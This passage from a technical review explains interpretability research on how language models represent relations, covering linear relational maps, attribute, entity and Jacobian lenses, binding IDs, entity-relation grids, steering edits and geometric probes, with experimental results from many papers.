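Across relations, the two scores correlated at 0.84 (0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B), so the relations that the map reads well are mostly the ones it can be used to edit. The 0.84 is favourable because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two scores agree as closely as possible. With β = 1, the correlation was 0.58. It was 0.74 when they kept β at 2.25 but chose layers and ranks to maximise faithfulness instead of causality.

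### Where the map stops working

For the sport that a person plays, the map works from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28, and then faithfulness collapses. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the later layers replace facts about the subject with information for predicting the next word. They tested this by removing the relation's wording from the prompt, so that it read "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". The next word after the subject was now the sport, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

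Edits stop working at earlier layers than readings do. For every relation, the best layer for editing was layer 11 or earlier. By the middle of the network, attention has already carried information about Miles Davis to later positions, where an edit at "Davis" cannot change it. Even inserting the real Cat Stevens state becomes less effective at about the same depth, so the problem is editing a single position, not W. The Othello edits had a similar problem when researchers changed too few layers.

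The rank of W† matters because inverting a matrix magnifies its weakest directions. If W multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the required change in o is 4 along the first plus an error of 0.1 along the second, a full inverse gives an edit of 4/2 = 2 along the first direction and 0.1/0.01 = 10 along the second. Most of the edit is then error. A rank-1 pseudoinverse drops the second direction and leaves only the edit of 2 along the first. In the example that Hernandez and colleagues plotted, causality improved up to a rank of about 256 and then fell, while faithfulness stayed stable. Small errors in weak directions hardly affect the map's forward predictions, so a map can read attributes well but still produce bad edits if its inverse keeps those directions.

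### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also applied their maps to hidden states at every token and layer and decoded the results into words, a method they call the attribute lens. It ranks possible answers for one chosen relation, while the logit lens ranks possible next tokens. In a prompt about the American senator Bill Bradley, one map gave his sport, basketball, and another gave his university, Princeton.

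The lens can recover a fact that the model does not output. In one test, each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and GPT-J then completed the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 prompts, the true answer was the model's top prediction 2% of the time. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. When the prompt instead told the model to repeat the falsehood exactly, the true answer ranked first 3% of the time in the model's predictions and 63% of the time with the lens. The same map can edit the answer to an ordinary question, so whether the model uses a readable attribute depends on the prompt as well as on the hidden state.

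### Frequency, grammar and phrasing

How often a model has seen a relation's facts in training is a good predictor of whether the relation has a linear map. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Across relations and eight stages of training, these counts correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It made no difference how early in training a relation reached the threshold.

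A model can recall a relation accurately even when its pairs are rare in the training data and its linear map is poor. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after five worked examples, but the causality of its map was only 44%. Those stars and constellations appeared together about 21 times on average. Most other relations that the model answered accurately had good maps, but it isn't clear how the model recalls the exceptions. Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered data, so the link they found between frequency and good maps is a correlation. Relations with frequent pairs may also be easier for other reasons, such as having fewer possible answers.

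Grammatical relations often need only the Ws part of the map. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested Ws without b on GPT-J. For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, Ws was 90% faithful and the full map 95%. For other relations, the figures were 40% and 61%. In Llama-7B, faithfulness for plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese was 56% without b and 68% with it, while for the typical colour of an object it was 19% and 70%. A plausible reason is that b holds what the answers have in common. Colours share a lot, and a default answer is often close, whereas a word's plural depends almost entirely on the word. Xia and Kalita did not test any edits.

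How well a linear map works also depends on the layer and the wording of the question. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) tested a definition of relational linearity from *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B a sentence and a question about it, such as which tense it was in, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the hidden state for the sentence alone. At middle layers, the probe matched the models' answers on tense and truth with F1 scores of about 0.90 or more, where 1 is perfect. For the language of the sentence, it scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma.

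Language and tense were readable from early layers, but truth was most readable in the middle ones. Asking about the language in Spanish or Italian instead of English lowered Gemma's scores by 12.5 points on average. Llama's scores fell only with Italian, by 6.7 points. For truth, changing the answer options from "True/False" to "Yes/No" or "Valid/Invalid" made little difference in Llama but a large difference in Gemma, especially in early layers. Hernandez and colleagues had found much smaller effects when they reworded prompts in GPT-J, where the faithfulness of the capital-city map stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across four wordings.

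LREs came close to the trained probe only on truth, and Valer and colleagues conclude that LREs miss some linear relations. The comparison is less direct because the two methods used different prompts, and they also measure different things. The probe learned from thousands of sentences and can succeed if any linear map recovers the answer from the hidden state, whereas an LRE needs the model's own computation from s to o to be nearly linear. If the probe succeeds on a relation and the LRE fails, the model may read out that relation nonlinearly. Valer and colleagues leave steering to future work.

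### Does linearity belong to the relation or to the subject?

A linear map can recover "trumpet" from the state at "Davis" only if that state already contains it in some form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out how this could happen in a transformer with one layer. Suppose the model must store R facts about each of N subjects. It can store them in each subject's vector as a sum of R parts, one for each attribute, and use the MLP only as a general-purpose selector that picks out the part for the requested attribute. The paper proves that a vector of 6R log N + 1 numbers is enough.

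Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on random facts about 4,096 subjects and found this structure. A separate linear map for each relation recovered the attributes almost perfectly when the vectors were large enough. They then inverted those maps, again with a truncated pseudoinverse, to change one attribute of a subject. The model's answer for that relation changed, and its answers for the other relations mostly did not. Hernandez and colleagues' causality score does not check other relations, so an edit would count as a success even if it also changed the model's answer about Miles Davis's birthplace. In a further test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained MLP and used the inverted maps to build subject vectors that encoded newly invented facts. The model answered many questions about these facts correctly without retraining. The frozen MLP could not have memorised them, so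 it must work largely as a selector.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five pretrained models. The probes identified attributes from the subject's hidden state well above chance, most clearly 50% to 80% of the way through the network. The team did not edit these models, so the causal evidence for the selector comes from the small models.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tried to predict the faithfulness of a map before fitting it. They took eight subjects of one type, such as countries, put them in the prompt "{} is known for", and averaged their Jacobians as for an LRE. They call the result an entity lens. In its simpler version, the lens for an entity e is

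mean of J_i s_e

decoded into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. A second version replaces s_e with s_e − s_i, to bring out what distinguishes e from the others. This version depends more on the choice of subjects. When all eight were French speakers, the subtraction removed what they shared with other French speakers, and "French" fell from rank 47 to rank 665 for those people.

A relation's score is how highly the lens typically ranks the answers the model gives to that relation's prompt. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the second version's scores correlated with the faithfulness of LREs at ρ = 0.74, and the first version's at 0.77. The second version's correlation rose to 0.78 after accounting for the number of possible answers and how common they are. How often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46, but Merullo and colleagues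 used it to predict causality rather than faithfulness, and in an earlier OLMo model.

The result is less stable in other models. Across seven models, the correlation for the second version ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74, and the plain logit lens did better in GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and, very slightly, Mistral-7B. Adding a line break before the prompt raised the correlation in Qwen3-8B from 0.34 to 0.66. The lens also predicted individual facts poorly. Within a relation, the median correlation between its ranking of an answer and the LRE's was 0.24. Some of these failures come from mistaken identity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top words included "Jewish" and "Israel", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to a rabbi named Henry Sobel.

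They conclude that linear decodability is largely a property of what the subject's representation already carries, rather than of the relation. But the relation matters too. The lens doesn't use it, but the score does, because it is based on the answer to that relation's prompt. Linearity also depends on how prominent the attribute is for that type of subject, so the same type of subject can have very different maps. In OLMo-3-7B, maps from people to the sport they play were 95% faithful, and maps from people to their fathers were 7% faithful.

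Another of their experiments separates the contributions of W and b in the map βWs + b. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they kept b from the capital-city relation and took W from the largest-city relation. The original and mixed maps each gave the capital for 12 countries. With W from a prompt about currencies, the number fell to 6, and with b alone it was 0. So for these relations, b largely determines which attribute the map gives, while W extracts facts about the subject, and does so more successfully if it comes from a similar relation. Grammatical relations must work differently, since Ws alone gives the right form of a word, which means W must encode the relation. All of these tests decoded the output of the recombined map without editing the model.

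### The Jacobian lens

The entity lens adapts a more general method. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged Jacobians over 1,000 varied prompts and over all pairs of an earlier and a later position, which gives one matrix J_ℓ for each layer ℓ. Their Jacobian lens ranks the vocabulary by

W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. Each word also gets its own vector in the hidden state, a row of W_U J_ℓ. A high score means that the state tends to make the model produce that word, now or later, in an average context.

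They used the lens to both read and edit hidden states, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the hidden state lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

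The vector for "ant" makes a model more likely to write "ant" almost by construction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) confirmed this effect in 19 smaller models. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector halfway through the network made that word the top prediction for 92% to 100% of the words tested. The change from 8 to 6 is stronger evidence, because the model had to use the new animal to work out a number. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the "ant" vector was not simply encoding "6".

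One edit can change the model's answers for several relations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model named. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for concepts that were strongly present in the lens before the edit.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with an ordinary difference-of-averages probe for the intermediate concept. A small set of lens vectors accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe vector's variance. Swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the edit from altering the concept's lens vectors in later layers. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little effect on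 the answer except through those later-layer lens vectors.

A word that appears clearly in the lens may still have no effect on the task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whatever they asked. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when they asked which language the passage was in or asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still did so in fluent Spanish.

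## A grid of entities and relations built while reading

GPT-J can answer that Miles Davis played the trumpet because it learned this in training. When a story says that Jose lives in Berlin, a model must get that fact from the story and keep Jose's city separate from everyone else's. Researchers call this the binding problem. Experiments since 2023 suggest that models solve it largely by tracking the order in which a text mentions things. In stories with several people and several facts about each, a probe can arrange the hidden states in a grid, with one axis for the person and one for the relation. Editing the hidden states along those axes shifts the model's answers in the expected direction, but the evidence for these edits is less exact than the evidence for what the probe reads.

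### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked where Bob lives. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. The hidden states of the k-th person e and the k-th country a are then sums of two parts:

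state(e) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

state(a) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms hold the content ("Bob", "Thailand") and the b terms hold the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt isolated the tags in LLaMA-30B by averaging the states of second-mentioned countries over many texts and subtracting the average for first-mentioned ones. The countries average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags. Accuracy then fell from at least 0.99 to at most 0.03. The score compares only the two countries in the text, so random answers would score about 0.5. A score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's country. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect.

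Swapping both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 0.97. This is a strong control, because general damage from two large edits would not cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

The tags also worked across tasks. The researchers erased the tags from texts with three people and replaced them with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the original task's own tags, 0.71 to 0.87 with tags from three of the other tasks, and 0.47 with tags from a task on biographies. Chance was 0.33. However, they found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

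### Order, names and pointers

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags have an order. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, starting with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. They ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the states of the box letters in the question. In layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention. Moving the state of "Z" along it in six equal steps changed the answer from coffee to stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. Each step gave the next object in the text except the third, which should have given the fourth object, a coat.

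This direction tracks order of mention, not distance in tokens, since adding filler words before the list hardly changed a box's position along it. But the direction doesn't show that two things are related. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to say only that the objects and boxes were "scattered around", the order of an object and the order of its box still matched closely. A monitor that relied on this match would report bindings where the text states none.

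Order alone also fails in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed a patch that separates three ways of finding an answer. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is about Tim. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is about Ann. They copied the last token's hidden state from the second run into the first. The model should then answer "jam" if that state encodes "the second clause", "ale" if it encodes "whatever Ann loves", and "pie" if it holds a pointer to the word "pie".

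Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and found all three. With 20 clauses, position controlled the answer at the start and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where many of the other answers came from neighbouring clauses. A formula combining the three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is identical. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every answer was equally likely. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also reports that position is a weaker explanation in the middle of the list for Gemma-2-2B.

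Whether a network develops such tags seems to depend on its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB, then swapped the average states for the two roles. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the swap made the models give the other pattern's answer only 5% of the time, although they solved the task. With 500 or more tokens, it did so almost every time. Accuracy alone therefore could not show which models had the mechanism. Li and Webb also found that varied data had a similar effect on binding IDs.

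### Two indices for each answer

One tag per pair is not enough when a story gives several facts about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) therefore gave each answer word, or attribute, two numbers, one for its entity and one for its relation. One of the paper's stories begins "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", and later adds that Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin.

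| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Each full story had three entities and four relations, and so 12 attributes. The dataset had 1,000 stories for each of five subject areas, such as people's cities or the countries where products are made and banned. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each story from a template into more natural prose. Dai and colleagues ran the stories through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and recorded the hidden state at each attribute. They looked for the relation in that single vector, rather than in the arrangement of several tokens' vectors.

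Their probe uses partial least squares (PLS) regression. PLS picks the directions along which the hidden states vary most closely with the labels, here the entity index and the relation index, whereas PCA ignores the labels. If W is the matrix of these directions, Wh gives the coordinates of a hidden state h, and a linear formula predicts both indices from those coordinates. Two to five directions were enough to predict both almost perfectly. The signal was strongest from about layer 10 to layer 20, and layer 15 gave the best or nearly the best results. Probes trained on random indices served as the control.

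The attributes form a rough grid when plotted on the first two directions. Attributes of the same entity line up in one direction of the grid, and attributes of the same relation line up in the other. The researchers call this a cell-based binding representation, with one cell for each pair of indices.

The order of the cells is weaker evidence than it looks, because PLS searches for directions that match the numbers it is given. Three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle have no natural order, but they line up as 1, 2, 3 along one direction and as 2, 1, 3 along another. Dai and colleagues also predicted unevenly spaced indices such as 1, 3, 9, 27 almost as well as 1, 2, 3, 4, and concluded that the model preserves order but not exact numbers. With enough directions, though, a linear formula can assign almost any numbers to well-separated clusters, so a scrambled sequence such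 as 1, 27, 3, 9 would have been a better comparison. The 2024 result on boxes avoids this problem because PCA found the order without labels.

### Moving an answer across the grid

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked it, "Based on the context, given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The answer is Berlin. A direct question, "Jose is now living in?", would repeat the story's words, so the model could answer by finding the earlier "now living in" and copying the next word, which some attention heads, called induction heads, are known to do. The indirect question never names the relation, so the model has to work out that Perm is where Sean lives and then find the same relation for Jose.

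They then moved the state of "Berlin" in the story towards a chosen point p in the plane of the first two directions:

s = p − Wh

h* = h + αWᵀs

The first line gives the distance to move in grid coordinates. In the second, the transpose Wᵀ turns that movement into a vector the size of the hidden state, and α scales it. If the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles, α = 1 puts the state exactly on p and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. The edit uses W both to read the state and to change it, so it assumes that the directions that best predict the indices are also the ones in which the model stores them.

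Dai and colleagues sampled 10,000 points across the plane. For attributes from 50 stories, they moved the attribute's state towards each point, asked the question that the attribute answers, and recorded the attribute's logit. The plane divided into regions, one for each cell, where that cell's attribute scored highest. The logit was highest near the centre of a region and fell smoothly towards its edges. Some cells were missing in some subject areas, and they put this down partly to reducing the grid to two dimensions.

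But the regions partly follow from the experiment's design. The edit is zero when p is the state's own location, so an attribute will score highest there if moving it in any direction does harm. If the harm grows with distance, the highest-scoring attribute at each point is the one that normally sits closest, and the map reproduces the grid that the probe already found. The map would therefore look the same if the edit moved states in the wrong direction. The paper lists α = −0.4 for this experiment, which in the equation as printed moves the state away from p. The sweep does show that an attribute's location affects the model's output. A more direct test would be to put "Perm" in Berlin's cell and see whether the model then gives Perm as Jose's city.

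The control used the formula h* = h + αWᵀWh, which stretches the grid by exaggerating each state's coordinates. As α increased, accuracy fell sharply in both models. When the researchers instead added the same coordinates along random directions, using h + αW_randᵀWh, accuracy hardly changed. The two edits are equally large only if W and W_rand have the same scale, but the comparison is still good evidence that the models are especially sensitive to the grid's directions.

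### Steering the question

The second set of edits changed the question but not the story. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model takes the relation index from the example's answer ("Perm") and the entity index from the name in the question ("Jose"). In their account, it combines the two at the last token ("to"), then retrieves the attribute in the story with the same indices. To make each steering vector, they averaged the difference in grid coordinates between tokens with index j + 1 and tokens with index j, then converted the result back with Wᵀ. They added the vectors in layers 10 to 20.

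- **Relation index.** In "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?", the answer is Austin. Moving "Phoenix" from relation 1 to relation 2 should change it to Berlin.
- **Entity index.** Moving "Jose" from entity 2 to entity 3 should give the birthplace of the third person in the story.
- **Last token.** Moving either index at "to" should have the corresponding effect.

All three edits lowered the original answer's logit and raised the expected answer's in all five subject areas and both models. The relation and entity edits also worked when the story was written as a plain table or template sentences, so their effect does not depend on narrative prose.

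These results support the proposed mechanism better than the sweep does, because the mechanism predicts a particular new answer for each edit. However, they show the average change in two logits, not how often the model's answer changed. An edit that only made the index less distinct could also lower the original answer's logit and raise those of the alternatives, so it would be useful to compare the logits of the other ten attributes in the story. Dai and colleagues also searched for the best α between 0.4 and 1.6, which favours a large effect. But a vector of average differences may miss part of what the model uses. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) notes that such edits can understate a mechanism if the binding is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces.

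Other experiments also suggest that the model looks back at the story when it gets a question. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes texts in which two entities each had colours. At the first entity's token, a probe recovered that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's (by 0.07 in Qwen and 0.09 in Pythia), and the advantage disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep a clean copy of each binding at the entity's token.

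### Meaning or order of mention

The entity index probably reflects order. The names and objects vary from story to story, so a probe could not identify Jose as entity 2 from the word "Jose" alone.

The relation index is harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third entities, or deleted some of them, while keeping the numbering that the first entity had established. A probe trained on the altered stories predicted the indices in the originals with an R² of about 0.8, and the reverse also worked. This rules out a simple count of facts within each entity. But relations are numbered the same way throughout a subject area, so "born in" is always relation 1. A probe that detected the meaning of "born" would pass this test without any information about order.

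Another of their tests suggests that meaning does play a part. They wrote stories in which some of the four relations were similar, such as "works as a coach" and "serves as an editor", and others were not, such as "hates being a guard". Attributes with similar relations had similar coordinates in the grid, and the pattern was much less clear in a random projection. The relation axis may therefore partly reflect meaning, and the fixed numbering may just happen to fit it.

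Simpler texts provide more direct evidence that order matters. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, used lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Zhou measured how the last token's state changed when the question moved from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists to get a vector. When Zhou added such vectors to questions about new lists, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended fact's answer in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length produced that answer in at most 0.01% of cases.

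The vectors encode the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. On texts like this, vectors chosen by the order of facts worked in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, and vectors chosen by the order of names never worked. A vector from sentences about eating also transferred to other relations with little loss once Zhou adjusted its length, which suggests that the relation's meaning has little influence on this part of the state. However, each of these facts had only one relation, so the result is stronger evidence about the grid's entity axis than about its relation axis.

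### Transfer to other texts

The grid is stable when only the layout of a story changes. Dai and colleagues wrote stories that left an entity and came back to it later, and the probes still predicted the indices well. R² also stayed around 0.95 across 13 combinations of entities and relations, many of which left cells empty. Probes did not transfer well between the simplest combinations and the most complex ones. In the simplest combinations, no two entities shared a relation, so the relation index alone identified the answer. Transfer from complex to simple stories recovered when the researchers predicted only the relation index.

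Probes transferred unevenly between subject areas. A probe trained on cities did not always work on jobs, so no single fixed matrix can read the grid in every subject area. Dai and colleagues propose that the grids have the same structure but sit in different places, and that adding a translation vector can line them up. Adding one raised the scores considerably. But they computed a separate vector for each cell, as the average state for that cell in one subject area minus its average in the other. Choosing the right vector therefore requires already knowing the cell, and adding it moves the cell's average to the correct place by construction. The vectors alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the unshifted hidden states did, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may contain index information. One shift shared by all 12 cells would be a fairer test.

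On Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents labelled with relations, the probe worked best on texts that resembled its training examples.

### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

Reading bindings from the hidden states can be useful when the model's answer is biased. Dai and colleagues used texts from earlier work in which, for example, the nurse is male and the CEO is female. The model has to connect the facts through the country where each person lives. Tulu-2-13B answered direct questions correctly about 56% of the time when the facts contradicted the stereotype. A probe for the entity index was right 94% of the time, compared with about 83% for an earlier method of reading bindings.

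*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested whether such a reading can correct the answer. The prompts paired eight nouns with eight action words, inserted 64 random tokens, and asked about one noun. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the correct word from the last token's hidden state at a middle or later layer. On questions that the models got wrong, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.321 across 14 models, which is 0.196 above the 0.125 expected from guessing among the eight words. The probe could therefore often read the correct binding, but it failed on most of these questions.

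The edit was tested on six pairs and eight models. Whenever the probe disagreed with the model, the edit pushed the hidden state from the average state for the model's answer towards the average state for the probe's answer. This raised accuracy in every model, by 0.168 on average and by 0.43 in Pythia-1.4B, without using the correct answers at test time. Random pushes of the same size corrected only 2% to 18% of wrong answers. The edit also spoiled 3% to 36% of the answers that had been right, because the probe sometimes makes mistakes.

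When Ravulapalli and colleagues used the correct answer as the target instead of the probe's guess, the edit repaired all the errors in some models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. A better probe would not have fixed the remaining errors in that model, because editing at that layer and token gave little control over the answer even with the right target.

### A curve for release dates

The cells of the grid are separate, but some concepts, such as dates, are continuous. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied how Llama-2-7B represents the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. The model learned these dates in training rather than while reading, but they provide another test of whether a fitted shape can guide an edit.

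An ordinary linear probe predicts the year itself. Modell's manifold probe also searches for other functions of the year that a linear probe can predict, such as one that is high in the 1980s and low elsewhere. For the steering experiment, it combined three such functions into a curve through the hidden states:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z)

Here z is the year, each f is one of the functions, and each u is the direction in which the hidden state moves as that function increases. The probe fits separate weights for reading f from the hidden state, so the best directions for reading and writing can differ, whereas Dai and colleagues' grid treats them as the same.

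To steer the model towards a year, Modell added 100·φ(z) to the state at the last token of a work's title. The test covered 1,400 works, every layer, and target years from 1950 to 2020. The score was the probability that the model completed the sentence with a year within two years of the target. The edits worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's actual release date. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although the dates were about as readable in those layers as in earlier ones. As with Miles Davis's instrument in GPT-J, the information may already have passed to later tokens by then.

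The edit's success and the best layer for it also depended heavily on the target year. Targets in the 1950s made the model less likely to complete the sentence with a year at all, while other targets had little effect on that likelihood.

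## Relations as the arrangement of several token vectors

In the grid of entities and relations, the single vector at "Berlin" holds both the person's index and the relation's. A model could also encode a relation in how several tokens' vectors are arranged, so that no single vector contains it. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, looked for such arrangements among three to six tokens in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In a second experiment, Kobrosly edited groups of hidden states in the two larger models and almost completely restored the clean run's answer. But the two experiments used different prompts, tokens and layers, and the edits may have worked only because they replaced nearly everything that differed between the clean and corrupt runs.

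### Distance and direction between two tokens

Pairs of tokens are the simplest case. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, ordered variables and social interactions. The polar probe is a linear map B into a smaller space, where the distance between two tokens should show how closely the text relates them, and the direction from one to the other should show the type of relation, such as "left of" or "below". Distance alone cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", so *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) added direction to an earlier probe for grammar.

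Words for related entities usually appear close together in a text, so a probe could detect their proximity instead of the relation. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences, ended each text with a list of the entities in a fixed order ("Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?") and applied the probe only to the tokens in that list. At layers 12 to 15, the probe's distances had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the true distances, and its predictions of relation type scored 0.50 to 0.70. Both scores were close to zero in an untrained network. Unfamiliar entity names lowered the probe's scores much more than unfamiliar wordings of the relations did.

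For the edit, they converted the probe's direction for a relation, p_r, back into the coordinates of the hidden state with a pseudoinverse:

v = B†p_r

They then added a multiple of v to the hidden state of the token that was the correct answer to a question. In the middle layers, adding v made the correct answer more likely and subtracting v made it less likely. As with Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps, the same matrix is used for both the measurement and the edit. But this test is easier to pass than theirs, because the edit doesn't have to produce a particular new answer. The experiment also compared adding v with subtracting it, rather than with adding a random vector of the same length.

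### The orientation of a group of tokens

Kobrosly's measure needs no trained probe. It starts from the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt at one layer, and a fixed random matrix reduces each of them to 64 numbers. If X is the resulting table, with one row per token, a singular value decomposition splits it into

X = UΣVᵀ

The first k columns of U give each token k coordinates, one for each of the k directions along which this prompt's hidden states extend furthest. The coordinates of an ordered group of k tokens form a k × k matrix, and the measure keeps only the sign of its determinant. Plücker sign entropy is named after Plücker coordinates, which describe a subspace using determinants of this kind.

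Suppose that k = 2, "Jose" has the coordinates (0.3, 0.1) and "Berlin" has (0.1, 0.4). The determinant is

0.3 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11

The positive sign means that the shorter turn from Jose's vector to Berlin's is anticlockwise. Swapping the order to Berlin, Jose makes the determinant −0.11. Lengthening either vector changes the determinant's size but not its sign. With three tokens, the sign distinguishes a right-handed arrangement from its left-handed mirror image.

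One sign means nothing by itself, so the measure compares many groups from the same prompt. If a share p₊ of them have a positive sign and p₋ a negative one, the entropy is

H = −p₊ log₂ p₊ − p₋ log₂ p₋

H is 0 if all the signs agree and 1 if they split evenly. A true group contains the arguments of one relation, always in the same order of roles. A scrambled group replaces each argument with one that has the same role in another relation in the prompt, such as Jose with Perm instead of Jose with Berlin. For a relation with r arguments, the score at rank k is

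D(r,k) = H(scrambled) − H(true)

If 19 of 20 true groups and 12 of 20 scrambled groups have a positive sign, H is 0.29 for the true groups and 0.97 for the scrambled ones, so D is 0.68. Kobrosly's full definition also includes groups of unrelated tokens, but their entropy cancels out of D.

Kobrosly predicted that D would peak at k = r. For example, if a model represents a relation among four things as an arrangement of four vectors, groups of four should have more consistent signs than the pairs and triples within them.

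### The peak at the expected rank

Kobrosly tested this on 100 synthetic prompts for each number of arguments from three to six. The margin in the table is D(r,r) minus the highest D at any other rank in the same layer, so a positive margin means D peaked at the predicted rank.

| Arguments | 8B: D(r,r) | 8B: margin | 70B: D(r,r) | 70B: margin | 405B: D(r,r) | 405B: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
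| 3 | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.306 | 0.313 | 0.114 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.462 | 0.228 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.826 | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.459 | 0.632 | 0.535 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.825 | 0.397 | 0.162 | 0.375 | 0.346 |

All 12 margins are positive. The table shows the best layer for each row, which favours high scores, so Kobrosly also chose the layers using half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. D at the expected rank, D(r,r), hardly changed and was positive in at least 98% of the held-out prompts in every row but one (88% for three arguments in the 405B model). This check did not cover the margins.

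A second set of prompts varied the templates and used predicates that did not indicate the number of arguments. Some groups also included the predicate's own token at the front, which should move the peak from r to r + 1. The margin was positive in 22 of 24 combinations. The two negative margins were small, at −0.028 for four arguments in the 8B model and −0.005 for three arguments plus the predicate in the 70B model. One of the positive margins was only 0.001. In the 405B model, all margins were positive, ranging from 0.043 to 0.195.

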